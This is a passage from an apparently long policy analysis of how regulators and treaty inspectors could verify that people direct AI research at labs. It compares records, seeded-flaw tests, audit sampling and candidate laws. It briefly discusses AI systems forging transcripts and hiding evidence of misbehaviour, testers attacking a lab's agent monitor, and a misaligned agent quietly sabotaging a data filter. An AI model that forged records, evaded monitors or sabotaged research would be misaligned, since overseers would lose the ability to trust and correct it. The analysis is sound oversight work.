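| Agent transcripts | What the researcher asked for and what the agents chose | What the agents showed the researcher before each click | Which questions the researcher asked |
| Experiment and compute logs | Whether a person or an agent launched each run | Whether runs began before anyone approved them | Nothing |
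| Approval timestamps | Nothing | Who approved what, and when | The longest time the researcher could have spent reading |
| Interviews | Who remembers having the idea | What the researcher remembers considering | Whether the researcher can explain the filter now |

### How easily a lab could fake each kind

Programmers usually keep code in Git, which records each change with an author, a date and a short message. Some coding agents add a tag naming the AI as co-author, and Chan and colleagues mention a proposal from the coding tool company Cursor for a standard way to label AI-generated code. A tag identifies who typed the code, which is a poor guide to who directed the work. If a researcher settled every rule of the filter and had an agent write it out, the code would be tagged as the AI's. The tag can also be missing. If a researcher had an agent build the filter on a personal laptop and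 then pasted it in, the code would be recorded under the researcher's name.

Git takes the author and date from the user's own computer, so anyone can enter false ones. But each entry in a project's history has a fingerprint calculated from its contents and from the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If a lab sent a regulator its latest fingerprint each week, it could not secretly change older entries before an inspection. It could still enter an agent's plan under a researcher's name on the first morning, and the date and fingerprint would be authentic even though the author was false.

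Transcripts are the best evidence about planning, because they contain the instructions that people typed. An inspector could see whether the researcher specified a minimum page length or wrote only "make training cheaper". But transcripts leave out conversations over lunch, sketches on a whiteboard and questions to a chatbot on someone's phone. An honest researcher who worked out the whole design on paper and then typed one line would look the same in the transcript as an inattentive one.

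An AI can write a convincing transcript in minutes, with hesitant human questions and a few wrong turns. The forger might be the AI system itself rather than the lab. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security. A false transcript is harder to match to records that other people hold, such as a cloud provider's log of when the session ran and how much computing it used.

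Records of experiments would be the hardest for a lab to invent, because experiments use chips and electricity. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log all the computing they use. The entry for a research job would list its owner, chips, time, code and data. It would also link to the agent that started the job, if one did, and to any jobs and agents the job started. An inspector could follow these links through the text-filter project and see whether a person was ever involved between one experiment and the next.

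A lab can mislead an inspector by mislabeling real jobs as well as by inventing fake ones. Dean and Larsen warn of misclassified research, lying executives and conspiracies that the leadership does not know about, and they consider the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That estimate covers only how much computing went to each purpose. Even a perfectly accurate log would not show whether the named owner of a job knew what it did.

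Approval timestamps can prove that a sign-off was nominal, but not that the researcher reviewed the work. A researcher who accepted a 20,000-line change ten seconds after it appeared can't have read it, but one who accepted it a week later may or may not have. A lab could also fake a review with a program that opens the files, scrolls through them and waits long enough to look plausible before approving. Inspectors would therefore catch careless labs with timestamps at first, but fewer of them after the first fine.

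Interviews are the only direct evidence of understanding, and the hardest to fake with AI, because a person without a computer has to answer unaided. Questioning the researcher and the manager separately could also expose a story they had agreed on. But interviews are weaker evidence of who planned the work. The analysts in the coin-flip trial remembered most of their decisions but seldom mentioned the agent when explaining them, so if an inspector had asked them who chose the method, their answers would have been honest but misleading.

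### Metrics for oversight

A regulator could ask labs for statistics instead of reconstructing individual projects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which concern oversight.

The first records how researchers spend their time. Software would classify the activity on each researcher's screen, such as designing experiments, instructing an agent or reviewing its output, and the company would report the average and median share of time spent on each. If agents' output grew fivefold while the time people spent reviewing it stayed the same, a regulator would know that each piece of work was getting less attention. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and could not distinguish someone studying the list of removed pages from someone who had left it open during a phone call. Chan and colleagues also expect staff to object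 on privacy grounds.

Oversight red-teaming tests whether a lab's safeguards would catch an agent that tried to undermine its research. Testers instruct an agent in a copy of the lab's systems to sabotage an experiment, plant a back door or manipulate a test result. They then report the percentage of attempts that the safeguards detect. A high score shows that the safeguards can work, but not how often agents misbehave without instructions or whether anyone responds to the alarms on an ordinary day. Bodkin and colleagues add that the metric, as Chan and colleagues describe it, mainly tests automated systems rather than what people understand.

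Outsiders have already run exercises of this kind. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

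Defect retrospectives come closest to measuring whether review helps. The lab takes a random sample of AI-generated code changes, analyses and training-run logs, and records who reviewed each one and how closely, what faults were found, when, and how serious they were. Suppose the rate of serious faults is 4% both for changes that people reviewed and for changes that nobody read. The reviews might be worthless, or the lab might be sending its riskiest changes to human reviewers, who cut the fault rate from 8% to 4%. To find out, the lab would have to choose at random which changes people review, and so let some risky ones through unread.

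The retrospective also counts only faults that somebody finds. A lab that never checked for missing languages would report no defect in the text filter until users complained that the next model was poor at Welsh. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened, and that people may disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis. A company might also record both a glance and a detailed audit as "human review".

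A permission list would state what agents may do without asking, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Labs already make these decisions, so writing them down takes little extra work. Chan and colleagues caution that the list may not match practice, since managers might grant exceptions freely or approve requests without thought. An inspector could partly check this by asking an agent to do something the list forbids.

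Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues worry that some would understate automation because they fear government intervention. They suggest that outsiders corroborate the results or run the surveys. Even accurate figures would not decide a legal case, because nobody has established how much review time is enough or what rate of defects is acceptable.

### Planting faults

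A seeded-flaw test measures reviewers more directly. An inspector slips known flaws into the work awaiting approval and counts how many the reviewers catch. For the text filter, the flaw might be a rule that deletes every page in one language.

A few faults are enough to expose a reviewer who does not read. Someone who normally catches 80% of such faults would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵), so if all five went through, the inspector could be nearly certain that the reviewer had not been checking at that standard. But five faults are too few to compare reviewers who do read, because someone who catches 80% of faults would find all five about 33% of the time, and someone who catches 60% would still do so about 8% of the time.

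An inspector can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain, a method Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested for software in the 1970s. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted faults, they are catching about 60%. If they also find 12 real faults, there were probably about 20, so about eight remain. The estimate holds only if the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. Many of the worst mistakes in research are poor judgements, such as trusting that a result from small models will hold for large ones, and these are harder to plant than a broken line of code.

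Airports have used a version of this test for decades. Software adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and reveals the fake if the screener does not react. This measures performance, and it should also make screeners better at finding real weapons, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common, as the experiment with cluttered pictures showed. Planting faults in AI research could help reviewers in the same way, which would matter more as agents improved and real faults became rare.

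Good results on projected images do not guarantee good results at the checkpoint. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including hand searches, and nobody had warned the staff.

People may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. American medical laboratories must regularly analyse samples whose contents an outside body already knows, and the rules require staff to handle them like patients' samples. In the 1980s the US Centers for Disease Control also sent disguised samples to 13 laboratories that tested urine for drugs. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, found very high error rates at many of them and concluded that laboratories seemed to take greater care with samples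 they knew to be tests. Staff who recognise a test sample can repeat the measurement, give it to the best technician or concentrate harder. Similarly, a researcher who suspected that a particular day's changes contained a planted fault would read those changes, even if they usually didn't.

A valid test therefore has to be secret, but somebody at the lab must know where the faults are so that none enters a real training run. That person could warn the reviewers. At San Francisco's airport in 2003 and 2004, staff followed undercover testers on security cameras and tipped off the screeners, according to a later investigation by the department's inspector general. A researcher might also pass every change to a second AI agent. If that agent finds the missing language, the lab's review process has worked, but the test has not measured whether the researcher understands the filter.

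### How many checks are enough

Random checks can quickly reveal a widespread problem, even though no inspector could examine every project. If a share *p* of projects would fail an inspection, each check passes with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* checks pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of projects that would fail | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
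|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

If a quarter of a lab's sign-offs were staged, 17 honest checks would very probably find at least one. But if only 10% of projects would fail, the checks would still find nothing about one time in six, so a clean result doesn't rule out a smaller problem.

The formula assumes that a bad project always fails its inspection. If cramming or coaching got half of the bad projects through, *p* would in effect be halved. The chance of finding a failure would then drop from 99% to 90%, both for 17 checks when 25% of projects are bad and for 90 checks when 5% are. Inspectors could make up for this by doing roughly twice as many checks.

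More checks would not help if the lab controlled the list of projects. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 projects, 250 of them without real human direction, and omits those 250 from the register it gives the inspector. Every project left on the register has real human direction, so the inspector would find no failures in 17 checks, or even 700, and would wrongly report with 99% confidence that fewer than a quarter of the lab's projects fail. The same would happen if the lab could postpone meetings that might expose a project until the inspector chose another, or refuse access to some projects as too sensitive.

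Compute logs could help an inspector find projects missing from a lab's list, because a hidden project still uses chips. Dean and Larsen propose that a company describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it says do not make its AI more capable, with a project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. A project with a tenth of the computing in that pool would have about a 96% chance of being picked at least once in 30 draws, and one with a hundredth would have about a 26% chance. An inspector could sample all research jobs in the same way, using the logs instead of the lab's list. A project that used as little computing as the one on weak supervisors would almost never be picked, so a regulator might need a second draw in which every project has the same chance.

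### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best current test of outside access. METR estimated the pace of research there, not how much people directed it, but it relied on the same kinds of records. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, for a total of about 1,100 hours. Bodkin and colleagues would need about the same amount of time for 22 comprehension audits.

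Bot Mutiny reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the scores included unreleased models and that METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access went beyond what METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. In an earlier exercise with four developers, METR had used the companies' best internal models and could read their raw reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

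In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the company had passed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which nobody could have worked out from the published report.

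METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions covered information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry for a company that fears a race, but METR said the redactions left readers to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

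Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Anthropic may still let another evaluator examine this, since computing allocation was among the measures it published in September and wanted outside evaluators to monitor. But computing records are the hardest to fake, and the company was able to withdraw them because the arrangement was voluntary.

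METR could still rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff estimated an average speed-up of 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Its team was not unanimous on the headline figure of about twice the earlier pace, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If careful evaluators with this much access differ so widely about speed, which they can partly measure with benchmark scores, an inspector should expect at least as much disagreement about how closely people directed the work. To judge that, METR would have had to choose projects at random and trace each one back to the people responsible, rather than interview 15 employees.

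METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Rules about money would not remove the pressure to stay on good terms with a company, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not need the company's permission.

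### A foreign inspector and a hostile host

Inspection under a treaty would be harder than inspection by a national regulator, because the government hosting the lab might be helping it to cheat. A national regulator can fine a lab that hides its records and can use the police to find them, but a foreign inspector has neither power, and the local police may be helping the lab.

Article IX of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers verification. It provides for interviews with researchers who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on neighbouring ones. It would also place auditors from the United States and China inside selected high-risk organizations, such as former AI labs and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. The auditors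 would look for work on restricted subjects. If the treaty restricted undirected research instead, they would have to judge how much humans directed the work.

The first obstacle is secrecy, because an auditor has to see the text filter to learn who designed it, and the auditor's own country may have labs that want to copy it. Anthropic redacted evidence from the public report of an American non-profit it had chosen itself, so it would presumably show much less to an inspector from China. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having an AI screen code, experiment logs and documents, and report only possible violations to the human inspectors. The inspectors would need to know that the AI had seen everything and that nobody had tricked or altered it. Screening would also work better for enforcing a ban on research topics than for testing how much a human directed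 the work. An AI might recognize a new training algorithm from the code, but code written under close direction can look the same as code that no human planned.

Under Article IX, the researcher's home state may oversee interviews "to ensure no misconduct". This is a legitimate interest, because the interviewer might threaten its scientists or try to recruit them. But a researcher whose government is listening will say that a person approved every step, whether or not one did. United Nations weapons inspectors faced this problem in Iraq. Hans Blix, who led them, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and that only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The refusals had therefore been poor evidence that Iraq was hiding them, and interviews approved by its government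 would have been no better as evidence that it wasn't.

Interviews abroad would be more reliable if researchers could bring their families and had somewhere to stay. The draft points to the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of a 1991 American programme, as a sign that incentives can help keep experts away from restricted work. A job offer might also persuade someone to explain how a lab really produces its approvals, but it would give them a reason to exaggerate.

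Auditors embedded in a lab would see more than visitors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps full-time resident inspectors at nuclear plants, a precedent that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites. An auditor who works in the building can sit in on the meeting where researchers adopt a filter, notice who asks questions, and drop in unannounced on a researcher who has just approved something. Daily work is much harder to fake than a file of signatures, and with auditors from two rival countries, the host could not fool the inspection by winning over one of them. But a lab, unlike a nuclear plant, can run its most sensitive agents in a data centre the auditors have never heard of, and leave them to watch a project that people direct closely.

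A hostile host could fabricate most of the evidence of human direction. It could backdate plans, have AI write the transcripts, coach the staff and have its own officials certify the timestamps. Depositing fingerprints of its records with a foreign regulator would stop it from rewriting old records, but not from writing false ones every day. The evidence most likely to remain reliable is partly outside the host's control: satellite pictures of buildings and cooling equipment, suppliers' records of chip sales, the abilities of the models a country releases, and the testimony of people who have left. If inspectors had physical access to the chips, they could also rerun a sample of the declared work and check the results. With this evidence, they might establish that a data centre spent a month on AI research, and even which experiments it ran, but they would still have only the host's word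 that a person had decided to run them.

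## Candidate rules compared on one case

A national regulator with a right of entry would have more evidence than a foreign inspector. It could enforce a rule about human direction if the legislature wrote a workable one. There are at least five ways to write such a rule, and the text-filter project shows how they differ. Suppose the lab runs three versions of the project, each with 20 workdays of agent effort.

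- Closely directed. A researcher decides to trim the text, settles the rules for dropping a page, fixes the acceptable loss of quality before any run starts and reads a sample of what the filter removed. This takes three days.
- Loosely supervised. The researcher asks for cheaper training. Agents pick the question, design the experiments and write a memo. The researcher sends back one version and approves the next, spending two hours in all.
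- Staged. Agents do everything, including writing a plan under an employee's name. The employee approves all six steps in half a minute, in a batch with 19 other projects.

### A ban on research without human involvement

> No person may cause an AI system to carry out AI research and development without human involvement.

All three versions are lawful. Even in the staged one, an employee approved the work, and a prosecutor would have to prove that nobody had any part in it.

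The ban would mainly affect people who openly want no human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues cite a research agenda by Lu and colleagues for automating AI research without human inspections, and the start-up Recursive, which embraces recursive self-improvement and has described automated ways to catch agents that cheat. Either group could probably comply by hiring one person to click "accept".

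A stricter reading of "involvement" would not help much. If a court required someone to take part while the work is under way, the staged project would still pass because of its clicks, but a student whose program tried a thousand settings for a small model overnight would have broken the law.

### Named approval of listed decisions

> No developer may start a training run above [N] chip-hours, put a new model into internal use, or reduce monitoring of its agents until a named person with authority to refuse has examined the evidence and approved the decision in writing.

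Pistillo and colleagues propose a list of decisions that need approval, and adopting a text filter is not on it. All three versions could therefore enter the training recipe without approval. The rule would apply only when the lab wanted to train its next large model. If the approvers then asked about the filter, only the closely directed project would have someone who could answer fully.

A drafter could add "adopt a change to a training recipe" to the list. The closely directed version would comply, and the loosely supervised one might, depending on whether reading an agent's memo counts as examining the evidence. The staged version would break the rule, but its log would contain the same approvals as the others' logs. To tell the versions apart, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and reporting how many the approvers override.

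### A cap on agent work per person

> A developer must assign all agent work on AI research to a responsible person. No person may be responsible for more than eight agent workdays per working day, averaged over a month.

The closely directed project uses 20 agent workdays over three days of a researcher's time, or about 6.7 a day, which is within the limit of eight. A researcher who spent two hours on each loosely supervised project and did nothing else would complete four a day, using 80 agent workdays, ten times the limit. The lab could bring this work within the limit by giving each researcher one project every two and a half days. The researcher would then have time to direct the work closely but would not be required to.

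To keep staging a thousand projects a year, the lab would need to name about 11 full-time employees, because the cap would spread the projects' 20,000 agent workdays over 2,500 human workdays. These employees would not have to be researchers or do anything. An inspector could confirm from the payroll that they exist, but the lab could also assign the projects to people who already have other jobs, unless the law required them to spend most of their time on the projects.

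The cap limits the total volume of a lab's agent work, so how strict it is depends on what counts as a workday. Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents, running around the clock, would work 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day and need 11,250 responsible people. If waiting time does not count, and the agents spend 80% of their time waiting for a human, as Anthropic estimates for Claude sessions, 2,250 people would be enough. The heaviest users would reach the limit first. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users seem comfortable working with many agents, while most use them sparingly. The lab could therefore reassign some agents to colleagues who are below the limit, either in practice or only on paper.

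### A duty to pass comprehension audits

> An auditor appointed by the regulator may examine the people responsible for any research contribution, at short notice and without AI assistance. If they cannot explain the contribution, the developer may not use or release any system that depends on it until they can.

The researcher in the closely directed version could explain which pages the filter drops and why. The researcher in the loosely supervised version knows the goal, the saving and the contents of the memo, but not why the agents chose that minimum page length. Bodkin and colleagues would require deep understanding of design decisions like this one, so this researcher would probably fail, or pass conditionally if the gap seemed minor. The employee in the staged version would probably fail at the first question.

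With 90 audits a year among 1,000 projects, each project has a 9% chance of being audited. But a lab that staged a quarter of its projects should expect audits of 22 or 23 of the staged ones. One failed audit could delay the lab's next flagship model if the filter was already in the recipe, so staging is much riskier than under a rule that someone can satisfy with a click.

Good work could incur the same penalty. A filter might save exactly what the agents predicted and still fail its audit because the only person who understood it had resigned. Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining team about two months to relearn an important system. Computer-verified work could also fail unless the law exempted it.

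### A presumption that research is autonomous

> The regulator shall treat AI research as autonomous, and require a licence for it, unless the developer proves that a named person chose the question and the method, understands the result, and could have refused to adopt it.

This rule moves the burden of proof from the inspector to the lab, so missing records count against the lab. Similarly, a taxpayer who cannot document an expense generally cannot deduct it. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence, so the rule suits a licensing system better than a ban enforced with prison terms.

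The loosely supervised version would need a licence because agents chose both the question and the method. A regulator who judged the other two versions on documents alone might accept the staged project and require a licence for the one a researcher did closely direct. That researcher may have kept few notes, while the staged project would have the most complete file of the three because an agent wrote it for the regulator. To avoid this mistake, the regulator would have to question the named person, as a comprehension audit does.

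### The five rules side by side

The last column assumes a lab that wants to stage 1,000 projects a year. The hours come from the invented figures used for the text filter.

| Rule | Versions it permits | What it wrongly catches | Proof it needs | Cheapest way to stage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on research without human involvement | All three | On a strict reading, a student's overnight tuning program | That nobody took part | One typed request, which takes minutes |
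| Approval of listed decisions | All three if recipe changes are off the list. If they are on it, the closely directed version and perhaps the loosely supervised one | Harmless changes that wait for a signature | That the approver had authority and examined the evidence | Approvals in batches, about 8 hours a year |
| Cap on agent work | The closely directed version, and the others if the lab has enough names | Agents that only watch training runs | Agent logs that match the payroll | About 11 idle employees, or the names of existing staff |
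| Comprehension audits | The closely directed version | Sound results that nobody left at the lab can explain | An oral examination by experts | A day's cramming for each of 90 audits, about 720 hours, if it works |
| Presumption of autonomy | The closely directed version if the researcher kept records, and the staged version if nobody questions the employee | Researchers who directed the work but kept no notes | The lab's records, and testimony | Files that agents write, about 83 hours a year |

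How each rule treats loosely supervised research matters most in practice, because such research resembles the work in which AI leads and a person supervises, which made up about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D in August. The ban on research without human involvement would not affect that work. A strict audit duty or a low cap on agent work would force the lab to change much of it.

### Progress can speed up while people set the goals

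A lab could obey all five rules honestly and still improve its models dangerously fast. If the law is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, human direction may be the wrong thing to regulate. The labs' own statements support this objection.

Anthropic describes three possible futures and thinks it is probably heading for the one in which AI development is largely automatic but "humans continue to set research directions and judge results". Gains would still compound in that future, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that self-improvement could occur "even while people remain involved". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to remain "part of the self-improvement loop".

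Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never learned to choose good research questions. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5%, and agents do the other 95% almost instantly, one researcher could direct 20 projects in the time that one used to take. At 2%, the researcher could direct 50. A rule about human direction would not limit this gain, though computing power would, since agents need chips to run experiments.

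As a regular test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these figures do not predict the speed-up of real training runs, which start from better code. People set the goal and the measure of success in both years, so a rule based on who planned the work would treat the two results alike despite the difference in speed.

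OpenAI reports a similar combination of automated experiments and human direction. An employee's account in Scribner describes the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI running experiments "as directed by humans". Fortune reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that people still set its research priorities.

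Some of the five rules would slow a lab down because they require human time for each piece of research. The cap ties the volume of agent work to the number of staff, and the audit duty requires someone to understand every project an auditor might pick. But a lab can hire more people, and agents get more done in a workday each year, so a cap of eight would become looser over time. A short list of approvals would take little time and hardly slow the lab.

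### Why direction could matter anyway

IFP, an American think tank, distinguishes two ways automated AI research could cause harm. It could make dangers arrive sooner, and it could weaken human oversight. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) similarly separates the risks of automating research from those of rapid gains in capability. Scribner sees the danger in a lack of human control combined with rogue agents, not in self-improvement by itself.

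Pistillo and colleagues describe the danger of a lab handing its research to an agent with the wrong goals. This danger does not depend on speed. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to have the wrong goals.

Suppose such an agent writes the text filter and makes it remove pages that would teach the next model to admit mistakes. The saving is real and the quality scores do not change. The researcher on the closely directed project has some chance of noticing because she reads a sample of the removed pages, while the researcher on the loosely supervised project has almost none because the same agents write the memo. The danger does not depend on how many projects the lab runs.

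Human direction also matters for accountability. If the next model behaves badly, someone at the lab must be able to find the change that caused it, reverse that change and answer for the decision to adopt it. If nobody at the lab understood the filter, the lab would have to ask the agents that built it.

Approval of listed decisions mainly serves accountability, because it ties each large decision to a named person. Comprehension audits serve control most directly, because people who understand the work are better able to notice and stop a fault. The cap supports control by giving people time to look at the work, and also limits speed a little. The presumption serves accountability by making labs keep records. The ban on research without human involvement does little for accountability or control today, but it would set an outer limit if labs began to remove people altogether.

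Control depends partly on speed, however. OpenAI has warned that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the technology could move too fast for people to follow or to intervene. A rule about human direction may therefore work only while something else keeps the pace slow enough for people to follow.

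### Rules without a human test

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, describes ways to limit the pace of that development directly. One option would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI R&D until some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training.

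All three versions of the text-filter project would get the same treatment, because the test runs would count towards the 5% whoever designed them, and the lag would require the agents to be older models whoever supervised them. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a nine-month lag would leave a lab with agents that can handle tasks about a fifth as long (2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8). A human signature would not change either restriction, so a lab would have no reason to stage one.

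AI Futures Project warns that a company could also cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models, counting the computing as customer service and taking the data back. Auditors enforcing the lag would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI R&D. Safety research is also hard to tell from research that makes models more capable, so the group would make labs publish the safety work. A company that used computing meant for safety research to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

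Rules of this kind restrict well-directed research as much as research that nobody watches. But the lag also helps with control, because it delays the point at which a lab's own agents are capable enough to sabotage its research or shape their successors. AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the lag would allow faster progress than the minimum allocations at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends starting with a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute rather than with moratoriums on data centres or six-month pauses in training.

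OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, would instead limit how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI would combine several tests, including perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. With a limit on perplexity alone, a lab could hold the score steady and still make the model more capable in later stages of training.

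A capability limit would permit the text filter in all three versions until the lab used the savings to build a model that reached a threshold. The human role would then matter again, because OpenAI wants the first safety check to test how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a lab would pass the check, so the rule's drafters could face the same problem of telling real monitoring from a formality.

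### Which developers a rule should cover

People outside large labs also automate research. Bodkin and colleagues note that open-source projects have already run fully automated research loops in which nobody reviews the intermediate results. A hobbyist or a graduate student could run the text-filter project on a model small enough for a single computer. Without a size threshold, the presumption of autonomy would require either of them to apply for a licence, and the audit duty would take up the time of scarce auditors.

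Bodkin and colleagues would start with the leading labs for that reason, and because those labs are likely to automate their research furthest. They argue that self-improvement on a scale that matters requires frontier models and large amounts of computing power and data, which hobbyists lack.

The size of a project is a poor basis for a threshold. Anthropic's study of weak supervisors cost about $18,000, so a law that exempted projects under $1 million would exempt it even if it had cost 55 times as much. The size of a training run is not much better. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* would give an international project a monopoly on training runs that exceed a set amount of computation and are meant to create AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies.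 The purpose test would exempt a very large weather model. But the text filter's experiments use small models and would fall below the computing threshold, even though their result goes into the next large model.

A threshold based on the developer would avoid this. The law could cover all AI research, however cheap, by any organization that spends more than a set amount a year on computing for AI. A covered lab might respond by paying a university or a small affiliate to run automated loops and then buying the results. The law would have to treat research that a lab commissions or buys as the lab's own, much as AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

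It is harder to decide whether the rules should cover start-ups. IFP recommends that near-term policies target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A high size threshold might exempt a company such as Recursive, which openly pursues self-improvement, while restricting a large lab that directs its agents closely. A low one would cover university groups that pose little danger. A legislature could set two thresholds. Developers between them would only have to report how much of their research AI leads, and the rules about human direction would apply once they grew past the higher one.
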